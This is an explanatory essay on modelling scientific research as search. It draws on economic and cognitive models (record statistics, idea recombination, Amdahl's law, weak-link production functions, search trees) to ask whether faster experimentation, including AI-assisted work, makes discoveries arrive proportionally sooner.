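# Scientific progress as search, and whether faster exploration brings discoveries sooner

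## What does it mean to treat research as a search?

Economists, psychologists and computer scientists often model research as a search. Researchers try options from a set of things that might work, and eventually one succeeds if they are looking in the right place. These models leave out most of scientific life, but they can be used to reason about how long a discovery will take and what would make it happen sooner.

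Suppose a laboratory wants a drug for some disease and believes that blocking a certain protein would treat it. Its *search space* is the set of compounds it could make and test, which is usually far too large to work through. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023) use much the same example in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*. They describe each compound by which of N molecular elements it contains, which gives 2^N possible compounds, or more than a billion with thirty elements. An *attempt* is one try at a solution, in this case a test of one compound (economists also call it a trial or a draw). *Verification* is checking whether the attempt succeeded, first in a dish and eventually in patients. The laboratory's *line of research* is the region of the search space where it spends its effort, in this case compounds that block the chosen protein. If that protein has nothing to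 do with the disease, the line of research is mistaken and no compound in the region will treat the disease.

The models fall into two families. In one, each attempt starts where the last one ended. In the other, an attempt is more like a random draw from a pool of possibilities.

### Steps towards a goal

Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who helped found AI in the 1950s, held that stating a problem means providing a test for solutions and a way to generate candidates. In their example from school algebra, a program could solve AX + B = CX + D by generating random numbers and testing each one in the equation. It could also subtract CX from both sides, then subtract B, then divide by A − C, reaching the solution in three moves. Both procedures are searches, but the second uses more information about the problem to choose each move. Newell and Simon considered this use of information to be the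 essence of intelligence when time and computing power are limited.

Choosing well which paths to explore saves more work when the goal is further away. If every position allows ten moves and the goal is six moves away, there are a million paths to examine. Some chess programs of the 1970s searched trees of a million branches or more, while grandmasters seldom explored more than a hundred.

Simon, Langley and Bradshaw (1981), in *Scientific Discovery as Problem Solving*, applied the idea to science. They argued that discovery uses the same component processes as solving puzzles, and their main evidence was a set of computer programs. Langley's BACON programs search tables of measurements for a quantity that stays constant, using rules of thumb such as "if two columns rise together, form their ratio" and "if one rises while the other falls, form their product". Suppose the table lists each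 planet's distance from the Sun, D, and its orbital period, P. The two columns rise together, so the program forms D/P. That ratio falls as D rises, so the program multiplies it by D to get D²/P. This new column rises while D/P falls, so the program multiplies those two, and the result, D³/P², is the same for every planet. The program thus reaches Kepler's third law in three attempts, although somebody had already put the right two columns in the table.

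On this account, the more people already know about a problem, the fewer attempts it takes to solve. Simon and colleagues distinguish strong methods, which experts have tailored to a well-understood domain, from weak methods, which work almost anywhere because they require little knowledge. An expert with strong methods hardly searches. At the frontier nobody has strong methods yet, so scientists doing the most original work solve problems much as novices do, reaching their goal only after "many halts, turnings, and backtrackings".

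Psychologists added that researchers search two spaces at once, one of hypotheses and one of experiments. Dunbar and Klahr (1988), in *Developmental Differences in Scientific Discovery Processes*, taught people to program a toy robot tank called BigTrak and then asked them to find out how one unfamiliar function worked. Participants had to find a rule that might describe the function and a short program to test it. Nineteen of the 20 adults succeeded. In a further study with ten adults, those who could not think of the right rule beforehand found it only by running experiments and generalising from what the tank did. Of 22 children aged about 8 to 11, two found the rule. The children understood that they should make the tank do things and watch, but they stayed with the kind of rule they had started from and did not check their hypotheses against earlier results.

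The same distinction applies to the drug example. The laboratory forms a hypothesis about which protein matters, then chooses experiments by deciding which compound to test next. It can run these experiments quickly and still not move beyond its first hypothesis.

### Draws from a distribution

The other family comes from economics and began with Stigler's *The Economics of Information* (1961), which analyzed how long a buyer should look for a low price when sellers charge different amounts for the same thing. In February 1959, for example, Chicago dealers quoted from $2,350 to $2,515 for an identical Chevrolet. Each visit to a seller is a draw from the distribution of prices, and only the best draw counts. Each further visit lowers the expected price, but by less than the one before. If half of all sellers ask $2 for an item and half ask $3, a buyer who visits one seller expects to pay $2.50.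 Two visits bring the expected price down to $2.25, three to about $2.13 and four to about $2.06. If prices are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the lowest of n quotes averages 1/(n + 1).

*A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (Evenson and Kislev, 1976) models a search for the highest crop yield instead of the lowest price. A research team tests n varieties, each test is a draw from a known distribution of yields, and farmers adopt the best variety if it beats the one they already grow. Each additional test adds a smaller expected gain than the last. The gain also shrinks as the variety in use improves, because a new draw is less likely to beat it. Eventually a test costs more than its expected return and the search in that distribution stops, although it can resume if tests become cheaper.

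Basic research differs from more testing in this model because it shifts the distribution upwards, widens it, or opens up a new one. Evenson and Kislev derive that if basic knowledge advances at a steady rate and the number of tests per period stays constant, the technology in use eventually improves, on average, at the same rate as basic knowledge. More testing keeps practice closer behind the science but does not make practice advance faster in the long run. This result assumes that basic research proceeds at its own pace whatever the testers do, which seems too strong for fields where test results feed back into theory.

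The model grew out of the history of sugarcane breeding, and records from a station in Barbados show unusually clearly how making more attempts differs from choosing a better direction. The station had long bred cane from random crossings. In 1929 it started a second programme of purposeful crossings to strengthen desired traits, and the two ran side by side for a decade. The old programme produced one successful variety for every 13,000 seedlings. The new one produced one for every 1,800 seedlings for its first five successes, and one for every 2,700 for the next nine, as diminishing returns began there too. To match the new programme with random crossings, the station would have had to test seedlings about seven times as fast at first and about five times as fast later. The counts are small, however, and the old programme was at a disadvantage because its easy improvements had already been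 found.

In practice the two families overlap, because researchers rarely draw blindly. In Agrawal and colleagues' 2023 model, the laboratory draws compounds from a pool, but it starts with those a predictive model ranks as most promising. *Efficient and Principled Scientific Discovery through Bayesian Optimization* (Yu, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which every result updates a statistical estimate of the whole space, which is then used to choose the next experiment. The method is meant for problems such as designing a new material, with 5 to 15 variables to set and experiments that each take days to weeks. By the paper's figures, researchers using traditional methods test less than 0.1% of the feasible designs.

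### How long a discovery takes

*Time to discovery* is the calendar time from the start of the work until a success that people can recognise as one. In both families it is a product of two factors:

**time to discovery = attempts needed × calendar time per attempt**

The calendar time per attempt is the average time between one finished attempt and the next, including making the compound, waiting for the machine, and reading the result. Its inverse is *throughput*, the number of attempts the laboratory completes per unit of calendar time.

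Suppose that one compound in 2,000 works, and that a laboratory tests 50 a week from a very large library, with no way to tell beforehand which compounds are more likely to work. The laboratory will need 2,000 tests on average, which take 40 weeks. The *hazard rate*, the chance per unit of time that the discovery comes given that it has not come yet, is about 2.5% a week. (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl count the hazard per test; multiplying by the number of tests per week gives the weekly rate.) In this simple case the rate stays the same however long the laboratory has been searching, so the time to discovery varies widely around the 40-week average. The laboratory has an even chance of succeeding within 28 weeks, and about one chance in seven of needing more than 80.

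If the laboratory buys more robots and tests 100 compounds a week, the expected wait falls to 20 weeks. The wait also falls to 20 weeks with the old equipment if a chemist notices that another class of compounds suits the protein better, so that one in 1,000 works. The robots halve the calendar time per attempt, while the chemist halves the expected number of attempts from 2,000 to 1,000. If the laboratory has picked the wrong protein, no number of attempts is enough. The hazard rate is then zero, and more robots only mean that the laboratory runs out of compounds to test sooner.

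The pace of attempts and the number needed are also not always independent. A laboratory that tests compounds in batches of 500 may test more per week, but it has to choose all 500 before seeing any results. If early results would have guided later choices, batching raises the number of attempts needed, which cancels some of the gain in pace.

Oliver Sourbut, who has written on the role of exploration in AI and in research generally, uses a finer division, with three factors that determine what research produces. Throughput is how quickly researchers run experiments and gather data. Modelling efficiency is how much general insight they get from a given experiment. Exploration quality is how good they are at choosing informative experiments.

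Modelling efficiency and exploration quality both reduce the number of attempts needed, and people sometimes group them as "sample efficiency", but they are different skills. When a compound fails, a laboratory with high modelling efficiency works out which part of the molecule caused the failure and rules out a hundred similar compounds. A laboratory with high exploration quality chose that compound because either result would have answered a question.

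Sourbut traces exploration quality to planning and to research taste, a learned sense of which experiments are worth doing. Some forecasters of AI progress now treat taste as a quantity to measure. Sourbut thinks it is largely specific to a field and that people acquire it mostly by doing research there. He also thinks even the best reasoner can't skip the experiments when the details are unknown, though good reasoning can help in choosing them. Running experiments faster may therefore also help indirectly, over time, because a group that runs more of them may get better at choosing them and eventually need fewer attempts. The size of this benefit probably varies a lot between fields. Taste also goes out of date, and it does so soonest in fast-moving fields.

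### What the picture leaves out

The formula assumes that the search space stays fixed and that people recognize a success when they see one, but either assumption could be wrong.

The astronomers who found Neptune were looking for a body that would explain anomalies in the orbits of other planets. Simon and colleagues concede that much of science has no such target. Darwin wanted to order the facts of biological diversity, a goal that gave him no clear test for a candidate theory, and just before Lavoisier's work a chemist would have struggled to say what the problem of combustion was. *Artificial intelligence for science* (2024) makes a related distinction between the "easy problem" of optimising a function that a scientist has already specified and the hard problem of continually revising the concepts in which scientists pose their questions. It places most applications of AI to science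 under the easy problem.

One response is to count more kinds of work as search. *A 4-Space Model of Scientific Discovery* adds two spaces to those of hypotheses and experiments, one for ways of representing data and one for kinds of experimental procedure, so that inventing a new term or a new type of experiment also counts. This keeps the vocabulary of search but undermines much of the models' arithmetic, because nobody can list in advance all the concepts a science might adopt, and without such a list a figure like "one in 2,000" has no clear meaning. The models therefore look most trustworthy for work like compound screening, where people can write down the candidates, and least trustworthy for discoveries that change what counts as a candidate.

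Recognising success is a separate difficulty. Only two of the 22 children in the BigTrak experiment found the rule, but 14 said they were certain that they had, so at least 12 were certain and wrong. Professional laboratories have better checks but still face this problem. The baseline model of Agrawal and colleagues leaves it out by assuming that no compound that fails to work passes the test. If the test instead wrongly passed 1% of such compounds, a set of 2,000 would produce about 20 false hits alongside the one real drug, and the laboratory would have to follow up all of them to learn which was real. *Uncertain Search* models a similar situation, in which an item's value remains uncertain after the draw and the searcher has to decide whether to keep it, discard it or examine it again. A searcher who discards too readily can throw the discovery away and lose more time searching.

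Several quantities determine how long a search takes, and an improvement may change only some of them. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026), in *AI in Science*, describe AI as a tool for "enhanced search over combinatorial spaces", with returns that differ between fields and between stages of the work. A robot that handles samples ten times faster shortens the calendar time per attempt, and a program that ranks compounds more accurately reduces the number of attempts needed. Neither will necessarily help the laboratory discover that it has chosen the wrong protein, or shorten the years it can take to learn whether patients get better. When someone reports that research in a field now runs ten times faster, it matters which of these quantities has changed.

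## Why do breakthroughs arrive at the pace they do?

Most research has no natural stopping point. A laboratory that wants one working drug can stop when it finds one, but somebody can always look for a faster algorithm or a crop that yields more. For such open-ended work, economists and statisticians often treat a breakthrough as a *record*, an attempt that beats every earlier one. The pace of progress then depends on how often records occur and how much each one improves on the last.

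### Records from a fixed distribution

Suppose a plant breeder tests new varieties one after another, and each yield is an independent draw from the same distribution. The first variety is automatically a record, and the second beats it half the time. The hundredth is a record only if it is the best of the first hundred. Any of the hundred is equally likely to be the best, so the chance is 1/100. In general the n-th attempt is a record with chance 1/n, and the expected number of records in n attempts is

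**1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n ≈ ln n + 0.58**

where ln is the natural logarithm. A breeder who tests 1,000 varieties can expect about 7.5 records, and one who tests 10,000 can expect about 9.8. The extra 9,000 tests bring only 2.3 more. This holds whatever the shape of the distribution, provided that two varieties never tie.

The waits also grow in proportion to the work already done. After 1,000 attempts, there is an even chance that the next 1,000 bring no record, and one chance in ten that the next 9,000 bring none. Long stretches without progress are normal in this model and don't mean that the breeder has become worse at the job. To keep records coming at a steady rate, the breeder has to raise the total number of varieties tested by the same percentage every year.

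*Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (Kortum, 1997) uses a model of search to explain why American patenting and productivity growth stayed roughly constant over four decades while the number of people employed in research grew sixfold. In the model, researchers draw production techniques from probability distributions, and a technique earns a patent only if it beats the best one known for the same good. Each patent therefore sets a record that the next must beat, so as long as the distributions stay the same, a steady flow of patents requires ever more research.

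A steady flow of patents gives steady productivity growth only if the average patent keeps improving on the existing technique by the same percentage. *A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum, 1994), the working paper behind the article, assumes that the distributions never change and shows that each must then be a Pareto distribution to meet this requirement. In a Pareto distribution, the chance that a draw exceeds x is x^−β for some index β, and a higher index means that very good results are rarer. This distribution is special because a draw that beats the current best has the same chance of beating it by, say, 20%, however good the current best already is.

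Jones (2022), in *Recipes and Economic Growth*, gives a short way to see what more research buys. After K draws, the chance that the next one beats the best so far, Z, is about 1/K. Under a Pareto distribution that chance is also Z^−β, and setting the two equal gives

**Z ≈ K^(1/β)**

With an index of 5, making ten times as many draws raises the best result by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6. Counting records gives the same answer. Ten times as many draws produce 2.3 more records on average, each typically about 22% better than the last, and 2.3 such improvements multiply to about 1.6.

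More draws help much less when the distribution has a thin tail, meaning that exceptional results become rare very quickly. If yields follow an exponential distribution, each record adds the same absolute amount on average. The best of 1,000 draws averages about 7.5 times the mean of a single draw, and the best of 10,000 about 9.8 times, a gain of 31%. Going from one million draws to ten million gains only 16%. With a normal distribution, the best of 1,000 draws is about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. In both cases, a research effort that grows by a constant percentage each year produces a growth rate that falls towards zero.

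Even with the favorable Pareto tail, long-run growth in Kortum's model equals the growth rate of research divided by β, the tail's index. If every researcher worked ten times faster, the number of researchers kept growing as before, and β were 5, techniques would eventually be about 1.6 times as good as they would otherwise have been at the same date, but their growth rate would return to its old level. If the population and its skills stopped growing, people in the model would eventually stop doing research.

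These results depend on the distribution staying fixed. In his 1994 working paper, Kortum kept the model simple by leaving out discoveries that create general knowledge and so improve later draws, as basic research does in Evenson and Kislev's model. He did not claim that such spillovers were unimportant. Jones notes that the 1997 article allows the distribution to shift.

### Combining old ideas

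*Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) models new ideas as combinations of old ones, much as an agricultural station develops new plant varieties by crossing existing ones. Each useful combination can itself be combined with other ideas, so the pool of possibilities grows with every success.

Matt Clancy's essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* works through an example in which new ideas come from combining pairs of existing ones. A hundred ideas form 4,950 pairs. If 1% of the pairs are useful, testing them all yields 49 new ideas. The resulting 149 ideas form another 6,076 untested pairs, which yield about 61 more. For several rounds this looks like ordinary growth, but by the sixth there are 153 million untested pairs. If each test costs $1 million, the entire US economy in 2020 could pay for only 21 million tests a year. From then on, progress depends on how many combinations people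 can test, and the number of possible combinations hardly matters. Weitzman therefore concluded that growth is ultimately limited by the capacity to turn potential ideas into usable ones.

Faster testing helps less early on, when researchers soon run out of pairs to test and have to wait for new ingredients. Later, ten times as many tests produce ten times as many useful ideas, provided that the useful share stays at 1%. Clancy questions that assumption. Combinations might become harder to make as their parts become more complicated, or better tools might make the useful ones easier to pick out.

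Jones combines Weitzman's rapidly growing pool of ideas with Kortum's assumption that ideas differ in quality. He imagines a cookbook of all 2^N recipes that include or leave out each of N ingredients. Each recipe's productivity is an independent draw from a thin-tailed distribution. If that distribution is exponential, the productivity of the best of K recipes grows in proportion to ln K. Better recipes therefore become exponentially harder to find, but each new ingredient doubles the number of recipes. Since K is 2^N, ln K is about 0.69N, so the best recipe's productivity grows in proportion to the number of ingredients. If that number grows by a constant percentage each year, so does productivity.

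In Kortum's model, which has a Pareto tail, each record is a large step and a constant flow of patents sustains growth. Jones's model has a thin tail, so the steps become proportionally smaller and growth needs more and more of them. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, which fit Kortum's model when he wrote. In 2019 they received 186,000. Changes in patent law may account for some of the rise, but Jones also cites a measure of breakthrough patents based on how their texts relate to earlier and later ones. That measure rose more than twentyfold over a century, but it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980, so the evidence for his model is suggestive at best. Teng, who asks whether recombining old ideas slows or sustains economic growth, also finds the empirical evidence on combinatorial growth limited.

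The larger difficulty is evaluating the recipes. Just 266 ingredients allow about as many recipes as there are atoms in the observable universe. Jones replies that people can reject most combinations at a glance (the economist George Akerlof's example was chicken ice cream), and that chess grandmasters find good moves among a vast number of possible lines. The chess comparison is only partly reassuring, because researchers at a frontier have far fewer finished cases to learn from than grandmasters, who can study thousands of finished games with fixed rules. Clancy notes that if each evaluation took real resources, the required effort would grow faster than exponentially and progress would slow.

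*Finding Needles in Haystacks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2017) models how AI affects discovery. In the model, a researcher can reach only part of the world's knowledge, and that share shrinks as the total grows. AI search tools widen the share, and AI prediction tools identify which combinations of the reachable ideas are worth trying.

### Have ideas become harder to find?

Kortum and Jones both expect a field to need more and more researchers to keep improving at the same percentage rate. Bloom, Jones and colleagues measured how many more in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020). They divided a growth rate by the number of researchers behind it and called the result research productivity. For the United States as a whole, they estimated the number of researchers by dividing spending on research and other intellectual products by the wages of highly educated workers.

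By this measure, American research effort has grown 23-fold since the 1930s, while productivity growth has fallen somewhat. Research productivity has therefore fallen 41-fold, or about 5% a year. At that rate, the country has to double its research effort every 13 years just to keep income per person growing at a constant pace, according to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Great Ideas Are Getting Harder to Find*.

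The decline also appears within individual fields, which matters because the national figures could hide a shift of researchers into new kinds of products. Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields and at a similar rate for reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. Research productivity also fell in more than 85% of the firms they examined.

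"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage, so its title can mislead. The paper concedes that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be more accurate. Under this definition, a researcher who adds the same number of bushels per acre each year counts as less and less productive, because the same gain is a smaller percentage of a larger yield.

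*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead and reaches a different conclusion. Over the last four decades, the average number of patents per unit of research input rose. Firms whose patenting grew faster still had faster productivity growth, and the strength of that link stayed fairly steady. But firms' average growth after accounting for their patents declined. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that ideas may have become harder to sell. If so, the problem would lie in the market, and faster research would do little to fix it.

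The two sets of findings are largely compatible. Patents per researcher can rise while growth per researcher falls if the typical patent is worth less. Patents would be worth less with Jones's thin tail, or if firms spent more of their research budgets defending market share, a possibility the MIT Sloan article raises. The most secure result on pace is probably the one for particular technologies such as chips, because Bloom and colleagues measured output directly, without having to value patents.

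Chips also show where the model of independent draws fails. Transistor density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by about 7% a year. If each chip were a fresh draw from one Pareto distribution, those rates would imply an index of about 0.2. A new record would then come about once every 15 years and typically improve density more than a hundredfold. Real chips improved in frequent, modest steps, and engineers began each step from the last design.

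### Bursts and stalls

In *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested the record model against more than 6.8 million attempts at about 6,700 tasks. They put the attempts at each task in order and marked each one that beat all earlier attempts.

| Field | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
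| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 |
| Kaggle data science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests on hard computing problems | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
| Laboratory experiments in wheel-building | 56 | 1,400 |

The same three patterns appeared in all nine datasets. Waits between records were heavy-tailed, so most attempts fell within a few long stalls. The attempts made since the last record remained a roughly constant share of the total, however large the total grew. Independent draws would also produce stalls like these.

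In every field, however, records accumulated faster than ln n, the rate that independent draws would produce. They also accumulated more slowly than n, the rate expected if each attempt had the same chance of beating the best so far, as in some models of cultural learning. Progress became harder as it went on, though much less so than in the breeder's case.

Third, long waits tended to follow long waits, and records tended to follow soon after other records. Neither independent draws nor a search with a constant hazard rate has this kind of memory. As a result, two tasks in the same field with the same number of attempts could end up with very different numbers of records, and the standard deviation of that number was roughly as large as its average. Some of this may reflect differences in difficulty. If a field mixes easy and hard tasks, a long wait suggests that the task is hard and that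 another long wait is likely, even if the search within each task has no memory.

Yin and Wang explain the patterns with a model in which a solution consists of very many components, each with a score between 0 and 1. The solution's overall performance is a weighted sum of the scores. Each attempt has the same probability of being a *radical reset*, which draws new scores for every component, and this probability is the model's only adjustable number. Any other attempt is an *incremental refinement*, which takes the best solution so far and redraws one component. The searcher keeps redrawing that component until the result beats the record, then moves on to the next.

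A simplified version with refinements alone shows where the bursts and stalls come from. If a component starts with a random score, the first redraw beats it half the time. The chance that it survives nine redraws is one in ten, and the chance that it survives 99 is one in a hundred. Most components therefore give way quickly, producing a run of records, but now and then the searcher meets one that is already almost perfect and gets stuck. The longer the search goes on, the worse the worst of these stalls becomes, and the average wait grows roughly as ln n. Dividing n attempts by an average wait of ln n gives

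**number of records, in proportion to n / ln n**

Adding resets does not change this growth law as long as some attempts are refinements. If every attempt is a reset, the draws are independent again and records grow only as ln n.

The explanation assumes a searcher who persists with a component through many failures. Someone who gave up on a component after, say, 20 failures would avoid the worst stalls, and with an unlimited supply of components, records would grow in proportion to n. A real design has a limited number of parts, which has the opposite effect. The model fits the broad patterns, but that alone doesn't show that people in these nine fields search this way.

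Yin and Wang's further tests give more direct evidence that refinement matters. Some of the programming contests let participants see each other's solutions from the start, while later ones hid them for the first two days. Open phases produced about 2.3 times as many records as hidden ones over the same interval. In data science contests that kept solutions private, whoever held the record went on setting new ones at a nearly constant rate, while the rate fell roughly as 1/n for everyone else, who had to beat a solution they could not see. Some of the extra records in open contests may have been trivial edits of the leader's code, so performance did not necessarily improve 2.3 times as fast.

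The models can now be compared on what a searcher gains by going from 1,000 attempts to 10,000:

| Model | What grows | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws, any distribution | Number of records | 1.3-fold |
| Jones, exponential tail | Best result | 1.3-fold |
| Kortum, Pareto tail with index 5 | Best result | 1.6-fold |
| Yin and Wang | Number of records | 7.5-fold |
| Weitzman, once untested ideas are plentiful | Number of useful ideas | 10-fold |

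A 7.5-fold increase in the number of records is not directly comparable with a 1.6-fold increase in the quality of results. A refinement in Yin and Wang's model changes one small component, and a contest entry that barely improves the best score counts as a record just as a large improvement does. But the 1.3-fold and 7.5-fold increases are both in the number of records, and the gap between them suggests that extra attempts help far more when people can build on the best solution so far than when they have to start afresh each time.

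All nine datasets come from work with a clear score, so any two attempts can be ranked. That suits Formula 1 and Kaggle, but it leaves out much of what people usually mean by a breakthrough. The superconductor data track the temperature below which a material superconducts, so a theory of why it does so would not appear in them. Yin and Wang also follow each of the 33 families of superconductors separately, so discovering a new family, arguably the most important kind of event in the field, would start a new task instead of setting a record in an existing one.

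The databases of materials and protein structures also leave out many failed attempts because they contain only what researchers reported or deposited, so the true number of attempts behind each record in them is probably higher than the data show. Because Yin and Wang measure waits in attempts, their results give no direct estimate of how many months or years a tenfold increase in throughput would save.

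## If the work runs ten times faster, does the discovery come ten times sooner?

It does if every part of the work runs ten times faster. Take the laboratory that tests 50 compounds a week and has a hazard rate of about 2.5% a week, and suppose that it has chosen the right protein and keeps the same staff. With a constant hazard rate h, the expected wait is 1/h, or 40 weeks. If every step runs k times faster, the laboratory gets through k weeks' worth of attempts each week, so the hazard rate rises to kh and the expected wait falls to

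**1/(kh)**

With k = 10, that is four weeks. Unlucky searches shorten in the same proportion, so the laboratory's one-in-seven chance of searching for more than 80 weeks becomes a one-in-seven chance of searching for more than eight weeks.

The argument holds even if the hazard rate changes over time. If every part of the search ran ten times faster, including the false starts and lucky accidents, the same events would happen in the same order, and the discovery would come in a tenth of the time.

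This is consistent with the case of the plant breeder, for whom ten times as many attempts brought only 1.3 times as many records. Suppose she needs 20 years to test 1,000 varieties. At ten times the speed she finishes in two years, so each of her records comes ten times sooner. If she carries on for the full 20 years, she tests 10,000 varieties and ends up with 1.3 times as many records as she would have had by then at the original speed.

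### Steps that keep their old pace

In most research, some steps don't speed up. Suppose each attempt takes five days, three to make a compound and two for cells in a dish to respond to it. New equipment makes compounds ten times faster, but the cells still take two days to respond. An attempt now takes 0.3 + 2 = 2.3 days, so the laboratory works about 2.2 times faster.

The computer architect Gene Amdahl made the general argument in 1967, about programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If a share p of the original time speeds up by a factor of k, the whole speeds up by

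**1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)**

Here p is 0.6 and k is 10, so the overall speedup is 1/0.46, or about 2.2. Even if the equipment made compounds instantly, the speedup could not exceed 2.5, because the cell test would still take two of the original five days. The test has become a *bottleneck*, a necessary step that does not speed up with the rest and so limits the whole. With compounds made ten times faster, its share of the total time rises from 40% to 87%. For the whole process to run ten times faster, at least 90% of the original time has to speed up.

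When several steps speed up by different amounts, the overall gain is a weighted harmonic mean of the separate gains, as *One Mean Can't Rule Them All* (2026) shows. Suppose a laboratory spends 20% of its time choosing compounds, 50% making them and 30% testing them, and these steps become 100, 2 and 5 times faster. The ordinary weighted average is 22.5, but the work runs only 3.2 times faster overall. Choosing compounds instantly would add almost nothing, while making them 4 times faster instead of 2 would raise the overall gain to 5.3.

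These results depend heavily on p, which people often guess. *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality* (2025) supposes that AI could address perhaps 30% of what holds back aviation, which caps the gain at about 1.4 times. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) gives an example from computer hardware design, assuming that writing a candidate design takes 20% of the time. A tool that does this step 20 times faster would make the whole process only 1.235 times as fast. The paper notes that AI may also speed up debugging and verification, which would raise the share.

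It also points out that real workflows are not serial. Amdahl's formula can therefore overstate or understate the gain. In the five-day example, the laboratory could test one compound while making the next. It would then finish a compound every three days, the pace of the slower step, and the new equipment would cut that to two days, a 1.5-fold gain instead of 2.2-fold. If making a compound had taken nine days and testing it one, the gain would be ninefold with overlapping steps and 5.3-fold without.

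The gain also depends on whether the slow step recurs with every attempt. Suppose the laboratory spends 16 weeks developing its test, which it does only once, and then needs 40 weeks of testing to find a drug. If only the testing runs ten times faster, the total falls from 56 weeks to 20, a gain of 2.8 times. For a problem that needs ten times as many tests, the total falls from 416 weeks to 56, a gain of 7.4 times. Harder problems benefit more because the fixed delay is a smaller share of the total time.

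The computer scientist John Gustafson made the related point in 1988 that people with faster machines tend to take on larger problems. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies both laws to work with AI agents. It assumes that the novel part of a task doesn't get faster, because a person has to think it through. More agents then do little to speed up a given novel task, but they can complete more routine tasks in the same time.

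### Tasks that partly replace each other

Amdahl's formula takes the amount of each kind of work as fixed. Researchers can often do more of one thing and less of another, for example by running more simulations and fewer experiments. Economists describe this with a *constant-elasticity-of-substitution* (CES) production function. For n equally important tasks, whose outputs r₁ to rₙ all start at 1, it gives

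**rate of progress = ((r₁^θ + r₂^θ + … + rₙ^θ) / n)^(1/θ)**

This is a type of average, and θ determines how well one task can stand in for another. The corresponding elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − θ), measures how readily researchers shift between tasks when their relative costs change. With two tasks, improving only one of them has these effects:

| θ | Type of average | One task ten times better | One task infinitely better |
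|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic | 5.5-fold | No limit |
| 0 | Geometric | 3.2-fold | No limit |
| −1 | Harmonic, as in Amdahl's law | 1.8-fold | 2-fold |
| Towards −∞ | Minimum | No gain | No gain |

When θ is below zero, the tasks are *weak links*. Every task is necessary, and the ones people do worst limit the total, however well they do the others.

Benjamin Jones (not the Charles Jones who devised the cookbook model) applies this function to research in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025). His example is a laboratory with a fixed budget that spends a third of it on machines, materials and buildings and the rest on people, roughly the split in American research. If θ is −1 and the machines, materials and buildings become infinitely productive, progress speeds up 2.25 times. Amdahl's law would give 1.5. The additional factor of 1.5 comes from spending the saved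 money on the work that people do, so with a fixed staff the gain would stay at 1.5. If AI can do only half of the non-human work, and the rest needs things like microscopes and particle accelerators, the gain falls from 2.25 to 1.44.

Much larger gains require machines to take over work that people do now. In the same example, suppose machines are infinitely good at everything they do. If they take over a quarter of the human tasks, progress speeds up fourfold, and if they take over 90%, it speeds up 225-fold. The range of tasks that AI can do therefore matters more than how well it does a few of them.

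Benjamin Jones takes his value of −1 for θ from his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which found θ below zero in all of the hundreds of scientific and technical fields it covered, and about −1 in the median field. Those estimates come from differences among the people on research teams, so he is assuming that machines and people combine in the same way. He also argues from experience. Inverting the matrix for one large regression by hand would take him a lifetime, and his computer does it in a minute, yet economics has not sped up by anything like that much. Charles Jones gives a reason in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), which is that people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

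Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*., study weak links in the whole economy. If tasks that account for a share s of spending become infinitely productive and nothing else changes, output rises by a factor of

**(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))**

They set σ at 0.3. The studies they cite put the elasticity between capital and labor at roughly 0.3 to 0.7, and they treat that elasticity as an upper bound on σ. With s at one third, the limit on the gain is about 1.2-fold if σ is 0.3 and 2.6-fold if it is 0.7, so its size is quite uncertain. They also cite, as evidence that σ is low, the fall in computers' share of income in American business from about 4.3% to 3.0% since 2000, despite enormous growth in computing power. All this evidence is about producing goods and services, and research may differ.

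*weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that the argument assumes a fixed set of necessary tasks and underestimates how general AI will be. Jones and Tonetti do allow for new ways of doing an old task, as when farmers replaced the ox and plough with a tractor. But researchers sometimes find they can skip a step altogether. The objection seems strongest where researchers could get the information from a slow step in another way, for example by replacing an experiment with a good simulation. It is weaker where the slow step measures the thing they want to know.

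### Search trees

Choosing better attempts saves time on every step that follows, whereas speeding up one step shortens only that step. In their work on AI in science, Agrawal and colleagues divide research into four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, generating designs, and testing. They multiply the stages' productivities, so doubling any one of them doubles total output, even if another stage is weak. These gains can't continue indefinitely, because no stage can succeed more than 100% of the time.

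Choosing well matters more the further away the goal is, as in chess. If there are b choices at each of d steps, an exhaustive search has to examine

**b × b × … × b = b^d**

sequences. With ten choices at each step, a program that checks a million sequences a day can search six steps deep in a day. A program ten times faster gets one step deeper in a day, and one a thousand times faster gets only three steps deeper. In general, a k-fold speed-up adds log k / log b steps.

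If the solution lies 12 steps deep, the original program takes a million days, or about 2,700 years. The thousandfold speed-up cuts this to 1,000 days, but each further step still multiplies the work by ten.

A better guide to the choices lowers b, the number of choices at each step. If the guide narrows ten choices to five at every step, the original program needs 244 days to search 12 steps deep, and if it narrows them to three, the program needs about half a day. Halving the number of choices divides the work by 2^d, which is about a thousand at ten steps and a million at 20. Agrawal and colleagues quote the line "Invention is discernment, choice" from the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who drew on Henri Poincaré's account of creative work.

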